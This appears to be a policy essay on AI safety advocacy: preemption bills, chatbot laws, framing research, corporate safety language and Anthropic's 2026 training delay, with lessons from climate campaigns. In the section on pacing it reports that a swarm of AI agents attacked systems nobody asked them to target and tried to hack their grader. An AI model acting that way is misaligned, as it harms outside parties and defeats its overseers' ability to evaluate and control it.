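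In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft that would have overridden state laws on developing AI, but not on using it, for three years. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Their FRONTIER Act is narrower, but it too concerns the duties that matter most to people worried about catastrophe.

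| Attempt | State laws it targeted | Laws protecting children | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years | Exempt unless they burdened AI unduly | Collapsed before the vote |
| Executive order, December 2025 | "Onerous" AI laws, through lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | Exempt from the federal law it called for | Still no court ruling on whether it can work |
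| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI, for three years | Untouched if they concerned the use of AI | Opposed by AI safety groups |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents | Exempt | Under revision |

Two AI safety groups cited families and children in opposing the June draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been "fighting for families and communities" while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but complained that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers.

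Carson's group also ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed that state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act should stand. The advertisements may have influenced her, but Democrats had also just won the House and no longer needed to concede as much.

### Deaths, lawsuits and chatbot laws

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, declining to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. His father and Garcia testified before a Senate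 subcommittee the following month.

Legislators moved quickly by the standards of AI policy. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires the makers of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has similar rules. It also requires chatbots to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets people who are harmed sue. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

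Bereaved parents drove this campaign, with lawyers who had already been suing social media companies. AI safety groups mostly joined a cause that others had made successful, so the laws are poor evidence of those groups' influence.

These measures also do little about loss of control. A company can have its chatbot remind teenagers every three hours that it is not human and still not know how to stop a more capable model from escaping. Rules on electricity bills are even less relevant. Anton Leicht fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause" whose popular demands push extinction risk out of the eventual legislation.

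Advocates of a wider campaign reply that testing, incident reporting and liability address both current harms and catastrophic risks. Incident reporting is their best example, because an agency that handles reports about chatbots and suicidal teenagers has staff and legal powers it could also use when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment.

Testing transfers less well from one risk to another. A company can check a companion chatbot by simulating conversations with distressed teenagers, but even a perfect score would not show whether the model would resist being shut down.

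A company that expects to be held liable for one death has a reason to be careful before releasing its next model. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction. If a disaster did $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, other people would bear at least four-fifths of the loss.

Politicians can also separate the two causes even when the same tools would serve both. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from making new rules on audits and incident reports but leave them free to protect minors.

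### Data centres and the environmental movement

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress to halt construction of new data centres, citing electricity bills, water use and emissions. Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium the same month. People who want to limit computing power could find allies in these campaigns, but local objections can be resolved without slowing AI much. A developer refused by one town may build in the next county, and a company can settle many local complaints by paying for its own power.

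*How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) examines eight reports and nine interviews with people at organisations including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. The reports use "justice" to connect the digital, energy and climate movements. They argue that AI companies and the fossil fuel industry strengthen each other, because data centres need power, AI helps to find and extract oil, and chatbots make climate disinformation cheaper to produce. One report calls for schools, hospitals and households to get electricity before AI does. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement for the 2025 Paris summit, with 15 demands for keeping AI within environmental limits.

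This is frame bridging by environmentalists, and it leaves little room for extinction risk. Conversely, one interviewee complained that people at earlier meetings on AI discussed racial bias and the collapse of democracy but hardly mentioned the climate. Another hoped only that other organisations would come to want environmentally sustainable AI, even if it was their "tenth priority". Low's sample is small and consists of early movers, and most interviewees stressed that they could not speak for their organisations.

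### Advice to leave extinction out

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social problems, advises advocates to steer people away from existential fears. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends these steps:

1. Define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in very large collections of data.
2. Add that it is not aware or conscious as people are.
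3. Show how people choose the data, design the system and use its results.
4. Explain that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases of an unequal society.
5. Give a concrete case, such as an algorithm that sends more police to neighbourhoods where they already make the most arrests.
6. Appeal to justice, and call for rules that make AI serve the public.

In focus groups and interviews, people who had worried about AI taking over seemed reassured when they read that it was not conscious. The FrameWorks Institute welcomed this because the participants then talked about what humans could control. Its toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), calls both "techno-dystopia" and the belief that AI is inevitable progress unproductive storylines. It also warns against describing AI as if it had intentions of its own.

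The advice rests on research with 8,255 Americans, but much of that research is old. FrameWorks Institute ran its survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so the earliest participants took part before ChatGPT was released. The last interviews were in August 2024. Defining AI by its ability to find patterns prepares people poorly for news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

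The reassurance is also a problem because safety advocates and their critics dispute whether people can control advanced AI, and whether a machine is conscious does not settle that question. According to MIRI, a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being aware of anything. An AI safety group could adopt the third step, which makes companies' choices visible, but it could not follow every step and still warn about losing control.

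### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics in AI ethics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first and third experiments used only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that tone would not affect the results.

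Reading about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

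One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero.

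So the distraction argument is probably wrong about individual readers, at least in the minutes after they read a headline. Legislatures are different, because a committee that spends a day on one bill cannot spend that day on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Groups that have widened their frame also need to know whether stories about chatbots and jobs make people less worried about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about immediate risks, but their paper concentrates on the distraction argument.

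### Purity, turf and control of the message

Past movements that extended their frames often quarrelled over purity and turf, and their leaders sometimes lost control of the message. AI safety has a similar dispute over purity. Leicht wants to keep extinction at the centre, while Sherman says that many people in the field refuse to take indirect routes and are "not getting anywhere". A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 illustrates his complaint. It drew at most a couple of hundred people, and one sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which few passers-by would have understood.

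Turf wars are harder to find, and the closest example is a disagreement over who should speak. McCoy thinks the people most affected by AI will fight hardest, but Transformer found that these people, including women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi, were the least represented in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains online creators to talk about AI risk, doubts that a movement without people like him can find a solution that benefits them. One of Low's interviewees similarly complained that a couple of individuals and one organisation had ended up representing the whole environmental sector on AI.

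Advocates have had the most trouble controlling their message. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The suspect had been reading about extinction rather than local concerns such as power bills, so it would be unfair to blame the wider frame for what he allegedly did. But many strangers online cheered him on, and they belong to the angry public that Sherman and McCoy hope to recruit.

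## When AI companies adopt the language of safety

AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of the AI safety movement more thoroughly than any government has. They employ alignment teams and publish safety frameworks, and in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down. A company that uses this language may be sincere. It may also have come to apply the words to easier problems, kept using them while resisting the measures they once entailed, or noticed that strict rules would hurt its competitors more than itself.

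### Four explanations for the same words

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups, the sociologist William Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice and whether its members got what they had campaigned for. He called acceptance without gains co-optation. AI safety researchers clearly have acceptance, since they have jobs inside the companies and seats at government summits, but what they have gained is harder to establish.

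A separate complaint is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

| | What the company does | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere adoption | Uses the word as the movement does and acts on it | It gives up money, time or market share that it could have kept |
| Dilution | Stretches the word to cover easier problems | It reports progress under that word while the original problem stands still |
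| Co-optation | Keeps the word and drops the demands | It praises the aim but opposes rules that would enforce it, or deletes a promise that is about to bind |
| Regulatory capture | Asks for rules that suit it | The rules cost its competitors more than they cost the company |

The four explanations overlap in practice. A chief executive can sincerely want a rule that also hurts a rival, and a word can lose its meaning without anyone intending it. Outsiders cannot see a company's motives but can often see what it gives up, so it helps to ask whether using a safety term still requires the company to give anything up.

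### Alignment, safety and responsible scaling

In 2014 MIRI called its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. "Alignment" then referred to a problem with machines that did not exist. In December 2021 Anthropic's researchers applied the word to a chatbot and described an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. The following month OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-3 under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. OpenAI's testers preferred answers from a new model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

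The researchers saw this as a first step towards the older problem, and it may have been. But "alignment" now also meant giving customers good answers. When OpenAI set up its team in July 2023 to work on superhuman systems, it needed a new word and chose "superalignment".

The two meanings still cause confusion. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) told business readers that alignment covers both human values and how well a model follows its user's instructions. Amodei hoped that a few extra weeks would improve the alignment of Anthropic's next model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that researchers are within even a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. Both could be right, since a company can improve a product's behaviour in weeks without solving the problem that worried MIRI.

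"Safety" broadened in much the same way. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI warned that a race to build artificial general intelligence might leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a careful project came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Five years later, *Our approach to AI safety* dealt mostly with children, privacy, hateful content and factual errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content, and 40 per cent more likely to give factual answers. Both improvements benefit customers, but neither has much to do with whether people could control a far more capable system. In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

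Khlaaf and Myers West think that the movement whose advocates complain of co-optation had already taken the word "safety" from engineering. To an engineer, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and a "safety case" is an argument that a particular system meets an agreed standard in a particular setting. They accuse both AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrowed these terms and stripped them of their meaning.

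"Responsible scaling" has the shortest and clearest history. ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the idea, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then commitments, including a promise to stop scaling. By 2025, about a dozen companies had published similar policies under names such as "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". Most of the new names did not imply that a company might have to stop scaling.

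Companies later weakened or missed several of their commitments:

| Company | Commitment | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured would go to superalignment over four years | In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received it |
| OpenAI | December 2023: track persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe | In April 2025 it dropped persuasion, and said it might relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them |
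| Google | May 2024: report publicly on the risks of its most advanced models | In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if the required safeguards were not ready | In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop alone |

Anthropic's change matters most, because the promise to stop had distinguished responsible scaling from ordinary testing. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it.

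Still, the frameworks have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both activated costly biological safeguards in 2025 because their own documents called for them. People also notice if a company deletes a promise it has put in writing.

### Measuring safetywashing

"Safetywashing", on the model of "greenwashing", is what critics call unearned credit for safety. Richard Ren and colleagues gave it a narrower meaning in *Safetywashing* (2024): presenting an improvement in a model's general capabilities as an improvement in its safety. They tested how easily this could happen, in three steps:

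1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted mixture of tests that best captures the differences between models. This single score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety benchmark, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

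The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models are ranked by capability, and their safety ranking is the same except that the third and fourth models swap places. The difference is then 1 for those two models and 0 for the rest, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. A buyer who knew only the capability ranking could guess the safety ranking almost perfectly.

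Real benchmarks came close to this. The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The result could also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Brier score and calibration error both assess whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the first was very strongly correlated with capability and the second only weakly. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

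A high correlation means that companies would have improved the score anyway, so they deserve little credit for it as safety work. The quality being measured can still have value, since a model that knows more does repeat fewer myths. The method also does not detect dishonesty, since a company might report a rising TruthfulQA score in good faith.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and researchers have since built tests that are harder to pass through general capability alone. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks the same year and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so a company that wants a favourable score still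 has many benchmarks to choose from.

### Anthropic and the word "pacing"

The companies' own staff popularised the term "pacing". In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance too fast for anyone to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, but it did not ask anyone to slow down.

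Amodei went further that September and gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were so simple that studying them for clues about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

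On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic had done since. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the other measures. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had restricted one model's use inside the company. It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

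Amodei still rejected a full stop, citing authoritarian states, AI's great benefits, and his belief that careful developers can make the risks very small. He wrote that he would stop if he lost that belief. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes good practices fashionable. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that a company at the front also pulls its rivals into racing towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

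### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings support him. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress on these tasks in six weeks in late 2026 as it did in twelve weeks in late 2025.

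Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, and there is no sign that caution cost shareholders money. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, however, as Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

The safety benefit also looks small when measured only in time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days announced. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

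The waiting period got less attention than the delay but would do more, if companies kept it up throughout the coming acceleration:

| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

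These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they leave out the delay's stated purpose of protecting the AI model from theft and improving its alignment. If the extra weeks prevented a single theft, they would be worth far more than three days.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic made good use of its announced six-week pause in pretraining. In a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter replied that someone would expose a fake pause. That may be right, but outside inspection would be better than relying on a whistleblower. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) points out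 in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

The delay is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because Anthropic gave up something that its competitors could use. But it is weak evidence of restraint, because Anthropic itself decided when to pause, what to pause and how much progress would be enough to resume. Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to stop even if its competitors did not.

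### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. The subscribers call this an illegal agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination began earlier.

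None of the four had promised a particular pace, so their public agreement with the essay fell short of a deal. But the suit shows that calling for joint restraint can expose companies to legal action, as Amodei had expected when he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

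The subscribers do not object when a company slows down on its own, so a company cannot use antitrust law as an excuse for failing to act alone. Anthropic's November delay is the kind of restraint they say they accept. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also used the extinction frame, warning that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies settled its safety by private agreement.

### Whether the movement is too close to the industry

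The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The second charge is only partly fair, because in February Anthropic announced its biggest retreat from those pledges and explained it to a national magazine.

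*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories. They include the heads of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also Émile Torres, who regards longtermism as a dangerous ideology, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. These people are too far apart to share a diagnosis of AI risk, but they all distrust one company's claim to be different.

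Nate Soares, who also signed, wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he was unsure whether it could be right to build a lethal technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely, but he was sure that anyone who did so had a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He thinks Amodei fails in this duty when he is evasive in public. When asked on television in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei responded by discussing what his former employee Jacob Coxon had meant and said the chance of things going wrong was not that high.

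Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, directs the complaint at the movement, which has "grown too close to AI companies". The signatures are evidence that this is not true of the whole movement, since the leaders of most of its campaigning groups had just denounced the company closest to them. The charge is stronger against funders and researchers. Two of the movement's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion in its stock market listing, and many of the movement's best technical people work there. This matters even if nobody is corrupt. Researchers who think the company does more good than harm will take jobs there and those who don't will leave, so the remaining safety staff will tend to approve of it.

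### What the companies pay for

Political spending is a useful check on what companies say because donors choose where the money goes. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports one set of national AI rules in place of state laws. It had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Meta set aside $65 million for its own campaign in state elections.

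In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes attempts to override state laws without a strong federal replacement. The gift funded candidates who would regulate Anthropic itself. It was small for the company, which announced the same day that it had raised $30 billion from investors, 1,500 times as much.

OpenAI's record comes closest to co-optation. It opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked Congress to require licences for powerful AI models. Time reported that the company had also lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Brockman's donations were his own money, and OpenAI may sincerely prefer federal rules to state ones. But a company gives up very little by supporting regulation in general while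 opposing a specific bill.

Anthropic is more exposed to the charge of regulatory capture. It already publishes a safety framework and risk reports, so a law that requires them adds little to its burden and may add much more to that of a less prepared rival. By contrast, a compulsory waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does, would hold back the leading company while those behind caught up. Donald Trump, a critic of the proposals, wondered why the companies wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulatory capture would have roughly the opposite effect, since it would benefit them.

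Anthropic's lobbying has lagged behind the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out pacing partly because the ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are showing what they will settle for. Six weeks later Amodei asked for more: a waiting period in law, government power to block dangerous models, and freedom for states to go further in most areas. He also said that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

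## What climate campaigners learned from security and health frames

Climate campaigners presented a scientific warning as a matter of national security and public health more than a decade before AI safety advocates tried the same approach. Researchers have since tested climate messages on well over 100,000 people, far more than have taken part in tests of AI messages.

### Generals and doctors

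In September 2006 CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the military, asked 11 retired generals and admirals to study how climate change might affect national security, according to the Wilson Center. Their report, published in April 2007, called climate change a "threat multiplier". The officers argued that drought, floods and food shortages would weaken governments already close to failing, that extremists would exploit the disorder, and that American forces would have to deal with the results. They also linked the problem to dependence on foreign oil. They wanted to add "a new voice and perspective" to a debate that President George W. Bush had taken up in that year's State of the Union address.

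Environmentalists and generals had seldom had reason to meet, as Mignone and Drapeau (2007) observed in *Climate of Subtle Conflict*, so this was frame bridging in the strict sense. The language persisted in the Pentagon's main strategy review, which called climate change an accelerant of instability in 2010 and used the officers' own term, "threat multipliers", in 2014. A couple of months later, in May, the officers now presented climate change as a more direct and immediate risk and called it a "catalyst for conflict", as Mogelgaard (2014) reported in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*.

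Doctors and public health officials began a similar effort at about the same time. The World Health Organization devoted World Health Day to climate change in 2008, and American health professionals gave their annual week of events the same theme. Most people thought of climate change as something that happened far away to nature, and in one American survey no respondent spontaneously connected it with harm to people. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication, wanted doctors to explain that it threatened more than "plants, penguins, and polar bears", as *Preparing a People* quotes him. He hoped to tie it to illnesses people already worried about, such as asthma.

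### Green pens, pink pens and angry readers

*Reframing climate change as a public health issue* (Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues, 2010) describes interviews in which 70 Americans read a one-page essay on climate and health. They came from six groups, ranging from the Alarmed, who wanted to act, to the Dismissive, who denied that there was a problem. Readers marked the passages they found helpful or unhelpful. Each of the 18 sentences scored +1, 0 or −1 based on these marks, so a reader's total could range from −18 to 18. The Alarmed averaged 9.3 and the Dismissive −4.6.

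Five of the six groups, including the Dismissive, preferred the sentences about the health benefits of climate policy to those about the health threats of climate change. Cleaner air and walkable towns were popular with everyone, but advice to eat less meat was not. The benefits always came after the threats in the essay, and this order may have made readers prefer them. Everyone also read the same essay, so the interviews could not show that health worked better than any other frame.

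In December 2010, Maibach, Nisbet and two other researchers compared three frames using a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. Each person read one of three articles of about 610 words, which had the same structure but stressed the environment, health or national security. Readers clicked on every sentence that made them hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article did the reverse.

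The security article was meant to appeal to conservatives, but the two most sceptical groups, which leaned conservative, reacted to it most angrily. Of the two sentences that annoyed them most, one reported the Pentagon's view that global warming was a key issue, and the other called limits on warming a "win-win" for the climate and national security. The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to promote a cause they rejected. They may also have disbelieved the claims.

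Only about 50 Dismissive people read each article, so the size of this backlash is uncertain. The Alarmed were also angriest after reading about security, but their anger may have been useful, because anger predicted action in the British trial of AI messages. Clicking on a sentence also doesn't show that a reader would support a carbon tax.

### A null result

In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans. They compared the usual justification for climate policy, reducing climate risks, with three alternatives: creating jobs and innovation, strengthening communities and preventing illness. They measured support for government policy, personal intentions and willingness to act as an environmental citizen. The alternatives did no better than the usual justification. Among people who doubted that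 climate change was serious, some estimated effects were negative, though not statistically significant.

Bernauer and McGrath did not test a security frame, and other wording might have worked better. But their explanation applies to most frames. By 2016 Americans had heard years of claims and counterclaims about the climate, so participants arrived "pre-treated", and one more paragraph could hardly change their views. Bernauer and McGrath thought people who knew little about the subject or had weak opinions might be an exception. For everyone else, they advised campaigners to keep talking about climate risk, because reframing uses up money and attention.

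The evidence on health frames is still mixed. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, a review, describes a study in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States in which health and environmental frames won more support for climate policy than economic or migration frames did. It also describes an experiment by McCright and colleagues in which the health frame's effect did not hold up when Americans, especially conservatives, also read a message denying climate change. Campaigners' audiences usually hear opposing messages too, so the second result is probably more realistic.

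### The large trials

Later researchers tested many approaches at once on the same outcomes. These included writing exercises, quizzes and statistics about what other people think, so most were not frames in Snow and Benford's sense. The results still give an idea of how much any short message can achieve.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches in 63 countries. To measure effort, the researchers paid for a tree for each page of numbers that participants chose to screen. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 approaches in the United States. People were most likely to share climate news after being asked to explain why it mattered to someone they knew, and imagining the future raised their intention to act the most. Feedback on personal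 carbon footprints, which environmental agencies promote widely, did not change behaviour.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten strategies that other scholars cited most. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, a Stanford-led trial published in January 2026, participants could write to their representative, and the researchers delivered the letters.

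| Trial | Participants | Largest effects on attitudes and commitments | Effect on costlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 in 63 countries | Belief up 2.3 points, policy support up 2.6, willingness to share information up 12.1 | No gain in tree planting, and some approaches reduced it |
| Sinclair and colleagues | 7,624 Americans | More sharing and stronger intentions | Measured intentions only |
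| Voelkel and colleagues | 13,544 Americans | Attitudes up 1 to 4 points | No gain in donations |
| *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* | 31,324 Americans | Public advocacy up 10 points, political advocacy up 6 | More letters and larger donations |

The gains are smaller for harder actions. The poor results on tree planting may be partly due to the study's design, because the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, and participants may have run out of patience. After the researchers adjusted for time, five approaches increased planting. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested an unusually personal message by showing American parents letters that an AI had written in the voice of their own child in 2050. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support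 for climate policy or their donations.

The Stanford-led trial is the most encouraging, perhaps because its exercises took 10 to 15 minutes. The approach that worked most consistently was telling people that campaigns such as the Sunrise Movement had already changed policy, and that joining in would make them happier and bring them friends. Appeals to guilt did not work, and the promise that climate action would also improve health and the economy had "null results in all categories", according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate*. Describing climate change as the greatest health threat of the century, which was tested separately, was not among the best approaches on any outcome.

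No approach in that trial presented climate change as a military threat. The nearest was a patriotic appeal to protect the American way of life, and it got the most people to write to their representatives. Its odds ratio of 1.27 implies that about 47 per cent of those who read it wrote a letter, compared with 41 per cent of the control group. Among Republicans, an appeal to keep America's landscapes pure and sacred raised financial support by 7 points, while most other approaches did little. So appeals to conservative values can help, at least when the message is about the country's own land rather than foreign wars.

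Nobody knows how long these effects last. Only a quarter of the participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, too few to tell.

### Laws, budgets and parties

The security frame changed some laws, nearly all of them about the military. In January 2008, Congress told the Pentagon to take climate change into account in its strategy documents, as the officers' report had recommended nine months earlier. In 2017, when Republicans controlled the House, 46 of them voted with the Democrats to keep a provision in the annual defence bill stating that climate change was "a direct threat" to national security, a rare crossing of party lines on climate.

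Funding followed slowly. For 2023 the Pentagon requested about $3.1 billion for climate-related work, mostly to protect its bases, which was 0.4 per cent of its total request of $773 billion. Even that came from an administration that had made climate a priority for many other reasons. The officers had wanted the United States to help stabilise the climate as well as prepare for the damage, but their former colleagues took up the preparation, which was already their job.

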